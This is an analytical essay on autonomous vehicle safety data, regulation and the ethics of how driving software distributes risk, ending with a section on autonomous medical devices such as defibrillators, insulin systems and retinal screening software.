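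The average combines very different results from different cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on only two crashes.

In San Francisco, the estimated safety benefit also depends heavily on which human crash rate is used for comparison. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high, because it gives extra weight to the busy districts its taxis serve and adds an allowance for injuries that drivers never report. The two sources also give different injury crash rates for Waymo (0.31 and 0.67 respectively), partly because the IIHS team left out incidents too slight for a reasonable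 person to report. Waymo's injury crash rate is 76 percent lower than the human rate on the IIHS figures and 90 percent lower on Waymo's, but Waymo's estimate relies on more adjustments.

The IIHS study isn't fully independent either. It relies on Waymo's mileage data, and Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. The IIHS researchers also had to judge from descriptions which crashes were reportable. To check their judgments, they looked for signs of police involvement, and found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked as reportable and 16 percent of the others.

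Injury comparisons favor driverless taxis in one respect, because the cars are often empty and have no passengers to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

The IIHS sample includes only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether driverless cars have more or fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The uncertainty interval runs from 62 percent fewer to 269 percent more. Waymo's longer record includes 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark.

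Insurance claims allow a safety comparison that doesn't depend on estimating which crashes would have been reported to the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to people driving the newest cars, with modern driver assistance. So the age of human-driven cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

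### The fatal crashes

News reports describe three fatal crashes involving a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. In one, in San Francisco, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one man died. The incident tracker Humanoid Liability says police arrested the Tesla's driver for vehicular manslaughter. The crash happened on 19 January 2025, a date the law firm Reyes Law also gives, though the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) says only "in January".

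Later in 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona died after running into a Waymo. The car was empty and slowing to turn into a parking lot, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. In August 2026 a human driver in Dallas hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk. The impact pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to police cited in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

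The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three. That assessment comes from press and police accounts, which a finished investigation could still correct. Reyes Law knows of no fatal crash officially blamed on a Waymo.

These crashes should still be counted, because the human figures also include blameless drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is about twice the death rate in the RAND calculation, partly because a collision between two cars counts once for each car. At 2.2 per 100 million, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles to June 2026, but the reports show two.

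A fleet as dangerous as those human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. This estimate is rough because the human data come from earlier years and do not include Atlanta. But it is consistent with Waymo's statement that it has not driven far enough to publish a separate result for deaths. The drop in serious injuries makes it reasonable to infer that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths, but the data on deaths don't yet prove it.

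### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

None of these results applies to another company. Operators must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how many miles their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often the other companies' cars crash. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes serious enough to be included in the IIHS sample, but whether that is a good or bad record depends on how far its cars had driven.

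*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This method can show that an operator has an unusual share of collisions at junctions, but it cannot show whether the operator crashes more often overall, because a company that doubled its crashes of every type would have the same mix.

For Tesla, even the crash descriptions are incomplete. The Vietnamese outlet Soha reports eight crashes of Tesla's two-seat Cybercab in NHTSA data from November 2026 (*Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, 2026). Four happened in driverless service in Austin, all below 5 mph and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, one of them at 53 mph on a motorway, and Tesla blacked out its account of what went wrong in all four of those. Tesla's cars also lack lidar, which Waymo and Zoox use, so there is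 little reason to expect them to perform as those companies' cars do.

NHTSA's order covers only American roads, so it provides no data on the taxis that Baidu and other companies run in Chinese cities. To make the same claim as Waymo, a Chinese operator would have to publish its crash counts and mileage and compare them with figures for human drivers on the same streets.

Reporting also depends on the companies' honesty. In 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later imposed a consent order on Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash.

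Waymo's own record also has limits. Its published comparison leaves out freeways and comes from cities with hardly any snow. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A regulator in a snowy city, or one considering freeway service, would need new evidence.

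### Harms without a crash

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no collision, so the event does not appear in any crash rate.

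Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, so the Waymo was no worse than the traffic around it. But Texas officials had already reported at least 19 such violations by Waymos since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025 Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case on 25 March. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

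In the January case, though, the software had stopped correctly and the remote worker made the mistake. A safety test that examines only the software would miss this, so it also has to cover what remote staff can see on their screens, how they train and how often they answer wrongly. US Senator Edward Markey (2026) questioned the companies and found that their standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely.

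Driverless cars have also got in the way of emergency crews. After a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 that killed three people and injured fifteen, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to the scene. *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that the ambulance had to take another route and that a police officer drove the car away. Over about the next twenty minutes, firefighters reported up to five more Waymos blocking emergency routes nearby. If a patient dies because a driverless car delayed an ambulance, the car's crash record will not include that death either.

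On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, cones and flashing lights. The agency rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and said that a car that cannot handle them is a danger to the public. It did not name companies or say how many incidents it had found, so the letter does not show how common the problem is.

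Human drivers block ambulances too, so a fair comparison would need rates for both driverless cars and people, such as violations per hundred stopped school buses encountered or obstructions per hundred emergency scenes. Operators could calculate the rates for their cars from the cars' recordings, and cameras like the ones on the Austin bus could supply much of the data on human drivers. Until someone publishes such rates, regulators have reports of individual failures but no measure of how driverless cars compare with human drivers.

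### What the law requires

British law holds driverless cars to a higher standard than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally before the government can authorise it. Ministers must also write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim excludes drunk and inattentive drivers from the comparison, and no one has measured the crash rate of the drivers who remain. The second resembles the positive risk balance proposed by Germany's ethics commission, which means less overall harm than human driving causes.

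One solution is to define a careful driver in numbers and test the car against that definition. UN Regulation No. 157 does this for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking hard. The system should avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided. The test is repeatable, but it covers only situations that someone has modelled.

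The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. For a taxi averaging 25 mph, that is one death in 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million. To prove this by the zero-event method, a company would need about 750 million miles without a death. The figure is indicative, and manufacturers can argue that their vehicles are safe in other ways.

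The United States has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA can order recalls, and it plans to write a list of "behavioral competencies" with tests for each. According to the planned rule's entry at the Office of Management and Budget, the tests must be objective, practicable and repeatable, and the agency will first ask for public comment. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that he wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million research project that will gather data for the standards.

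Meanwhile, the agency has been removing obstacles to deployment. In July 2026 it exempted Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi from parts of eight vehicle standards, the first commercial exemption for such a vehicle. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that the agency's autumn proposal covers lamps and turn-signal controls, not driving behaviour.

One weakness of fixed tests is that manufacturers can prepare for them. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA argues that regulators should also test what a car does when ordinary rules stop applying, such as when a police officer waves it through a red light, and should define what a remote helper may authorise. California has moved towards this. According to Centrum.cz, its new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency services and two minutes to clear their cars out of an area officials have closed.

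A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 illustrates the difference between the American statistics and the British test. The Santa Monica Daily Press, drawing on the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that a pupil got out of a car in a queue near a school and hurried across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo going 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. In the American statistics, this is one injury crash, to be compared with the many that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Under the British test, investigators would have to ask whether a careful and competent driver, seeing a line of cars near a school, would already have slowed below 17 mph.

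## Deciding how a driverless car may spread risk among people

A car that slows down beside a school delays its passengers by a few seconds and lowers the risk to any child who runs into the road. Crash rates add everyone's injuries together, so a regulator cannot tell from them whether a fleet protects its passengers, or saves them time, by putting people outside at greater risk. To judge that, the regulator has to look at the rule by which the car chooses its path.

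### The crash that cannot be avoided

Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail as it nears a crossing with five people on it. If it stays in its lane it will kill them, and if it swerves it will kill one person on the pavement. Philosophers call this a trolley problem, after Philippa Foot's 1967 example of a runaway tram whose driver can steer away from five people towards one. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90 percent of people accepted diverting a trolley with a switch but only about 10 percent accepted pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five.

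Hölzer's article reviews a book by the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the lawyer Lando Kirchmair, who devised a car version of the footbridge case. An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small driverless car, with one passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think a car may swerve to reduce the number of deaths but may not use that passenger as a barrier. There is no widely accepted explanation of why the two cases differ. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had famously defended turning the trolley, gave up that view in 2008. Because the intuition that the cases differ is so hard to justify, it is a weak basis for software that will run in every car.

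Hölzer argues that a car should brake by default instead of swerving. Braking makes the impact less severe for whoever is in front, and the car does not have to count potential victims. Present systems can miscount a group anyway, and they cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status. Under a strict braking rule, some people would die who could have been saved, for instance where the car could have missed everyone by swerving onto an empty grass verge. Such a swerve sacrifices nobody, so a rule could allow it and still forbid the car to steer at a bystander.

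### The same choice in ordinary traffic

A driverless car overtaking a cyclist on a two-lane road has to decide how much room to leave. Moving further out protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, which raises the risk for its passengers and the people coming the other way. Waiting behind the cyclist protects all of them but delays the passengers. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich points out that such routine choices about braking and distance determine which road users face more risk.

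The probabilities are tiny on any one trip, but a fleet overtakes cyclists constantly. If it overtakes ten million a year, and a narrower gap raises the chance of a serious injury each time from one in ten million to three in ten million, the change would cause two more serious injuries a year on average. While a human driver who passes too close makes a careless decision about one cyclist, an engineer who sets the gap makes a policy for all ten million, usually with time to think about it.

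### What millions of people chose

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors to choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. In a typical pair, a driverless car with failed brakes would kill either its passengers or the pedestrians ahead. The researchers varied details such as the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories.

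According to MIT News, the strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters based on their respondents' answers. The western cluster covered North America and much of Europe, the eastern many Asian countries, and the southern Latin America and countries with French influence. Respondents in the eastern cluster favoured the young less strongly. Hölzer notes that too few people in African countries took part for a distinct African cluster to emerge.

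Programming these preferences into cars would be a mistake, and some of the researchers never intended it. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the experiment, has said that the team included social status to show the limits of using such surveys for policy. Few people would defend a law under which cars spare executives before homeless people, even if most participants chose that outcome.

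The website also forced visitors to favour one side. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a smaller study of fewer than 1,000 people, who could also choose to treat both sides equally. Hölzer reports that the share who favoured people of high status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 percent when people had that option. Paulo and Kirchmair say that 81.6 percent still preferred to save the greater number. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and believes they reversed the figures, and that 81.6 percent actually chose equal treatment. If he is right, even the preference for saving more lives depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

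Paulo and Kirchmair still think public opinion should count, because rules for public roads need public support. They propose favouring policies that fit both widely held preferences and established moral theories. This would screen out prejudice against low-status people, since no serious moral theory supports it. It helps less when theory and opinion conflict, and Hölzer objects that they largely leave open how to balance the two. The survey also described deaths as certain, so a preference for saving five people over one does not show how many seconds of delay people would accept to make a cyclist safer.

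### The German rules against weighing people

In 2017, before the survey was widely known, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry rejected its most popular answers in twenty rules for automated driving. Under the rules, cars should drive defensively to avoid dilemmas. If a crash is unavoidable, they must put human life ahead of animals and property. They may not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and nobody may offset one victim against another. The commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

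The German parliament wrote part of this into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. A car licensed to drive itself must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. When the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The statute is less clear than it seems. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic, so it is unclear whether a car may swerve to hit one person instead of five. Riding a bicycle is not obviously a personal characteristic either, so the statute may allow software that gives cyclists extra protection because they have no metal shell. Age is harder to deal with because a frail woman of 85 will usually suffer worse injuries than a man of 30 from the same impact. A car that ignores age underestimates the harm to her and may choose a path that is worse for her, but a car that takes her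 frailty into account weighs her by a characteristic that the law requires it to disregard. A regulator could resolve this conflict by requiring cars to leave everyone the distance that a frail person needs.

### Can the state plan for deaths in advance?

The German reluctance to offset victims against one another has a constitutional basis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order fighter jets to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers were about to use it to kill people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in February 2006 on two grounds. The constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this way, and shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as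 mere objects in an operation to save others.

The government's side had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The Court answered that human life has the same protection no matter how little time a person has left. It also rejected as unrealistic the idea that anyone who boards a plane agrees to its being shot down. The Court treated an aircraft carrying only the attackers differently, because they would be held responsible for a danger they had created themselves.

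The judgment seems to rule out a law that orders cars to drive into one bystander to save five pedestrians. In both cases the state decides beforehand that innocent people will die for the benefit of others. But a minister facing a hijacking knows which passengers will die, and the order gives them nothing in return. When engineers write the car's software, nobody knows who will be standing where. If each person were equally likely to be in any of the six places, each would have a five-in-six chance of dying if the car went straight on and a one-in-six chance if it swerved. Each would then have good reason to want the rule, including the one who turns out to be on the pavement.

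The ethics commission accepted a version of this reasoning. It thought that programming cars to minimise casualties could respect dignity if it reduced every road user's risk to the same degree. That condition is difficult to meet in real traffic, because chance does not decide who is inside the car and who is outside it. A rule that favours passengers can only harm someone who walks everywhere. The argument from ignorance therefore supports rules that lower the risk for each group of road users, but not rules that make pedestrians worse off so that passengers can be safer. The Constitutional Court has not ruled on driverless cars, so it is unclear whether it would accept even the stronger version of the argument.

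### Turning the principles into a planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that makes explicit how risk is distributed. At each moment, the software generates many possible paths for the car and estimates how each would affect every road user nearby. It sorts the paths by whether they meet its requirements, gives each path in the best available group a penalty score, and follows the path with the lowest score.

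Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst possible harm). The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will move. The severity comes from American crash records and depends on each party's change in speed. For road user A hit by road user B, with masses *m*, that change is:

Δ*v*(A) = *m*(B) / (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × the speed at which they meet

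If an 1,800 kg car hits a cyclist while moving 5 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 4.8 metres per second and the car's by about 0.24. The cyclist's change in speed is twenty times as large, and the cyclist has no bodywork for protection. By design, the model excludes age and gender.

The planner then combines five principles:

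- **Lowest total risk.** It adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of people.
- **Equality.** It penalises differences between people's risks.
- **Priority to the worst-off.** It penalises the most severe harm that anyone could suffer.
- **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but never ignores them completely.
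- **A maximum acceptable risk.** It rejects any path above a set limit if a path below the limit exists.

The principles can lead to different choices. In an emergency, for example, path A might give a pedestrian a risk of 0.028 and a passenger a risk of 0.002, while path B gives each of them 0.017. This example uses the simplest form of the worst-off rule, which compares the highest risk on each path.

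| Rule | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 0.030 | 0.034 | A |
| Lowest risk for the worst-off person | 0.028 | 0.017 | B |
| Smallest difference | 0.026 | 0 | B |
| No one above 0.020 | Over the limit | Within it | B |
| Lowest total, counting the pedestrian at half because she crossed on red | 0.016 | 0.0255 | A |

Path A has the lower total risk, but the pedestrian bears fourteen times as much of it as the passenger. Path B spreads the risk evenly but raises the total by 0.004. Someone who thinks only the number of injuries matters should choose A. But the pedestrian gains nothing from the taxi ride, so anyone who asks whether she could reasonably object will probably choose B.

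The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues treats the worst-off in a less obvious way, by comparing the worst possible harm on each path regardless of how likely it is. Suppose path A carries a 4 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian with severity 0.7, and path B, which is faster but further from her, carries a 2 percent chance with severity 0.85. Her risk is still 0.028 on path A and 0.017 on path B. But the worst harm is now greater on path B, so this version of the principle favours path A, where she is more likely to be hurt.

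To stop such unlikely harms from dominating, the formula raises severity to a power. With equal weights for total risk, equality and worst harm, and no discount for responsibility, a power of 10 gives path A a cost of 0.069 and path B 0.214. With a power of 30, the costs are 0.041 and 0.025, and the car takes path B instead. In this example, the exponent decides whether the pedestrian or the passenger carries more of the danger. An engineer could easily regard it as a technical setting, and a regulator who reads only the list of principles would miss it.

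The responsibility principle has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues want it to discourage people from stepping in front of driverless cars just because they know the cars will stop, but they admit that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. If the software must also disregard age, it would give less weight to the safety of a seven-year-old chasing a ball, just as it would for a reckless adult. It is safer to use the principle to protect blameless bystanders than to penalize people who make mistakes.

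In 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one that considered only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks recorded for each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, and the risks to the car were about the same. The ethical planner had a smaller advantage when the team compared injuries in simulated crashes, though there were few crashes to count. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. They used equal weights only as an example and think society should choose the actual weights.

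### Later planners

Risk also depends on what other people can see. A driverless car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may detect both vehicles' positions exactly, while that driver cannot see it coming. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the Geisslinger planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Their criticism seems right about uncertainty but less so about severity, since the formula above already assigns very different harms to a cyclist and a driver.

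Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to others and can minimise the car's own risk (the selfish setting), other people's risk (the altruistic setting), or the average of the two. At one simulated junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle on the selfish setting but waited on the other two. Over 683 scenes, the averaging setting raised the car's own calculated risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent compared with the selfish one, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car in much greater danger for little extra benefit to others.

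This suggests that a small sacrifice by passengers can produce a larger gain for everyone else, which equal concern for all road users would favour. However, the percentages describe a calculated cost, not injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, because there are almost no good models of this yet.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a planner by trial and error instead of giving it a formula to apply to each path. Training rewards the software for progress and smooth driving and penalises it for putting people at risk, using the lowest-total, equality and worst-harm terms from the Munich work. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report lower risk than their comparison systems without a loss in driving performance. A learned planner may handle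 messy streets better than a formula, but its priorities are harder to inspect, because an auditor has to test its behaviour in many scenes rather than change one weight and see which path the car takes.

### People the car fails to see

Li and Okhrin assume that the car has correctly detected everyone around it. If it misses a pedestrian, even the fairest planner will give that person no weight.

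The evidence that pedestrian detectors work less well for some groups is clearest for children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is less settled. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern found that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin, and that time of day and partly hidden bodies did not explain the difference. The first version of the Li study also reported a gap by skin tone, but the summary of the revised version emphasised age.

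Both studies tested research software on still camera images. A commercial taxi's cameras capture a person many times as it approaches, and its lidar and radar, if it has them, do not depend on skin colour. The gap on the road could therefore be much smaller, or close to zero. Children are still harder for any sensor to detect because they are small. Hölzer traces unequal detection to sensors, to training data with too few examples of some groups, and to the way engineers tune and score the software. Better data and scoring can reduce the last two causes, but the sensors limit what anyone can achieve at a given distance.

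To close the detection gap, engineers have to label children as children in the training data and measure how often the system misses them. This uses a personal characteristic, but it fits the purpose of the German ban because the aim is to detect people equally well, not to choose between them. Regulators should ask for detection rates by body height and skin tone, measured at the same distances and in the same light. Where a gap remains, the car can make up for it by driving more slowly near schools.

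### Harm by algorithm

Distributing risk fairly does not settle whether a person's rights are violated when a driverless car injures them. The philosopher Linda Eggert starts from the ordinary view that violating a person's right means breaching a duty owed to that person. A driverless car cannot have duties, because it cannot understand or respond to moral reasons. If it kills a pedestrian and no engineer or operator breached a duty, it is unclear whether anyone violated the pedestrian's right to life.

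Eggert considers three solutions and finds none satisfactory. The first treats the death as bad luck, like a lightning strike, but people chose to put the car on the road, and the victim seems to have a claim that someone struck by lightning lacks. The second, which draws on Thomson, is to accept that a right can be violated even if no moral agent is involved. Critics find this absurd because it implies that a falling boulder could violate rights too. The third is to program the car to behave as if it had duties. That may produce the right behaviour, but the car would not understand why that behaviour matters.

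Eggert's puzzle has a simpler answer when it concerns how risk is distributed. If a manufacturer sets a car's planning software to save passengers two seconds by passing cyclists at an unsafe distance, the people who chose that setting have wronged those cyclists, even if the car never hits one. The puzzle is most serious for harm that nobody chose or could have foreseen.

She also asks whether a car may do whatever its passenger could have done as a driver. A driver may give her own life some priority over a stranger's, and nobody would expect her to steer into a wall to save two strangers. But a state that approves software must treat all its citizens' lives as equally valuable, so it may have to require more impartiality from the car than morality requires of a driver. This counts against the selfish planner. The state could still allow a modest preference for passengers if it had a reason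 that pedestrians could accept, though it is hard to think of one for a taxi.

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a German philosopher, objects to using calculation to decide whom a car should put at risk. Writing with Nathalie Weidenfeld, he recalls the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot pulls a man from a sinking car because he has a 45 percent chance of survival, and leaves a girl whose chance is 11 percent. For Nida-Rümelin, a constitutional democracy protects each person's rights and does not add up lives to find the best total. People facing a tragic choice judge the situation and may feel guilty afterwards, whereas a car only carries out an optimisation that its makers settled long before. He adds that a car programmed to minimise injuries might aim for the best-protected vehicle and so punish people for buying safe ones. It might also hit a bystander to spare six people who had walked into the road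 without looking.

These are strong objections to a planner that only minimises total risk. They apply less to one that first rules out steering at bystanders, then limits the risk it may impose on anyone, and optimises only among the remaining paths. Such a planner still calculates, but so does any authority that sets a speed limit of 50 instead of 30 kilometres an hour and accepts some extra deaths in return for shorter journeys. If a right to life forbade every small risk to others, nobody could drive. Nida-Rümelin can answer that a speed limit does not pick out a victim, which is why the ban on steering at bystanders has to come before the calculation.

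He also claims that driver assistance could deliver all the safety gains while a person stays in charge. Hölzer cites road safety researchers who think that a driver with good assistance could, under certain conditions, be as safe as a fully automated car. But Waymo's cars have had far fewer insurance claims than even new human-driven cars with modern assistance. On that evidence, a city that insisted on assisted human drivers where Waymo operates would accept more injuries to keep the choice with a human driver.

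## Testing medical AI that acts without a clinician

A fair test of medical software compares it both with a competent clinician and with the care its patients would otherwise get. While a city that rejects driverless taxis still has human drivers, a patient whose clinic rejects the software may have no alternative, because no doctor could act within seconds or because the nearest one has no appointments for two months. The software's risk is easier to justify than a taxi's in one respect, since the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit.

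### Devices that have acted alone for decades

Surgeons first implanted an automatic defibrillator in a person in 1980. The device sits under the skin and monitors the heart's rhythm through a wire. If it detects a rhythm that would kill within minutes, it delivers a shock. Nobody approves the shock, and the patient is often unconscious by then. In a trial that Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2002, 14.2 percent of heart attack survivors with weakened hearts who had the device died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8 percent of those without it.

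Defibrillators can also misread a harmless fast rhythm as a lethal one, and a shock is painful and frightening for someone who is awake. In a 2012 trial, Moss and colleagues compared settings in 1,500 patients. When the device acted only at 200 beats a minute or more, the risk of a first unnecessary treatment was about 79 percent lower than with conventional settings, and the risk of death was 55 percent lower. The trial revealed that doctors had been setting the devices to act too readily.

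Automated insulin delivery works more gradually. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts the coming level, and a pump adjusts the flow of insulin. Too much insulin can kill, and the system works while the user sleeps. Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) tested one system in a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Users of the system increased their share of time in the target glucose range from 61 to 71 percent, while people who used a sensor and an ordinary pump stayed at 59 percent. Most such systems still need users to enter meals, so they are fully autonomous only overnight and between meals.

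People have good reasons to accept these devices that have little to do with intelligence. Each device does one job within limits that a doctor sets. Trials compared it with the care patients would otherwise get, and the patient agreed to it beforehand. It also gets quick feedback. The defibrillator detects whether the heart's rhythm has returned to normal, and the glucose sensor detects the effect of a dose within hours. Prescription software lacks such quick feedback. If it wrongly renews a drug that is slowly damaging someone's kidneys, it may receive no sign of the damage for months, so someone else has to look for the error.

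### Diagnosing eye disease without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents blindness, but many people with diabetes skip the regular eye examinations that would find the damage. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to check for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs each retina twice. The software checks image quality and looks for signs of damage. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months.

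Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial that supported the software's authorisation in 2018. They enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. The software flagged 87.2 percent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 percent of people without it (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets set in advance, 85 and 82.5 percent. They describe the 2018 version, so a clinic that buys the product today should ask for results from the version it will run.

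Out of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, the trial's percentages would give these results:

| | Referred to a specialist | Told to test again in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 84 | 816 | 900 |

About half of the 171 people referred would have the disease. The other 84 would spend an afternoon at an eye examination, which many of them were due to have anyway. The 13 patients whose disease the software misses face the greater danger, because they may ignore blurred vision after a reassuring result. They make up 1.6 percent of everyone the software clears. The disease usually progresses slowly, so if they return for next year's test, it may still catch the disease in time.

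An eye specialist might miss fewer than 13 people with the disease, but can only examine patients who attend. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. All of those offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22 percent of those referred for an ordinary eye examination had one within six months. Of the patients with an abnormal result from the software, 64 percent went on to see a specialist. At these rates, about 56 of the 87 people in the table whose disease the software detected would see a specialist. Ordinary referral would identify at most 22, and only if the specialist missed nobody. The gap is large, but the calculation is only a rough guide because it combines accuracy in adults with attendance among young people.

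Results from routine care are similar. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, a hospital and clinic group in Maryland, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the rate of yearly eye testing rose 7.6 percentage points more between 2019 and 2021 at clinics that adopted autonomous testing than at those that did not. The clinics were not randomised, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain. Clinic conditions can also undermine a good program. In Thailand, Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) found that a different eye-screening system, built by Google, rejected 21 percent of the images nurses took, often because of poor lighting. Some patients whose images were rejected then had to travel to a specialist they might not have needed to see.

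### Normal chest X-rays and surgery

Autonomous chest X-ray software is designed to report only on X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and it leaves the rest to a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for such a product in 2022. In the United States, regulators have mostly cleared chest X-ray software to sort the queue or mark suspicious areas, with a radiologist still reading every image.

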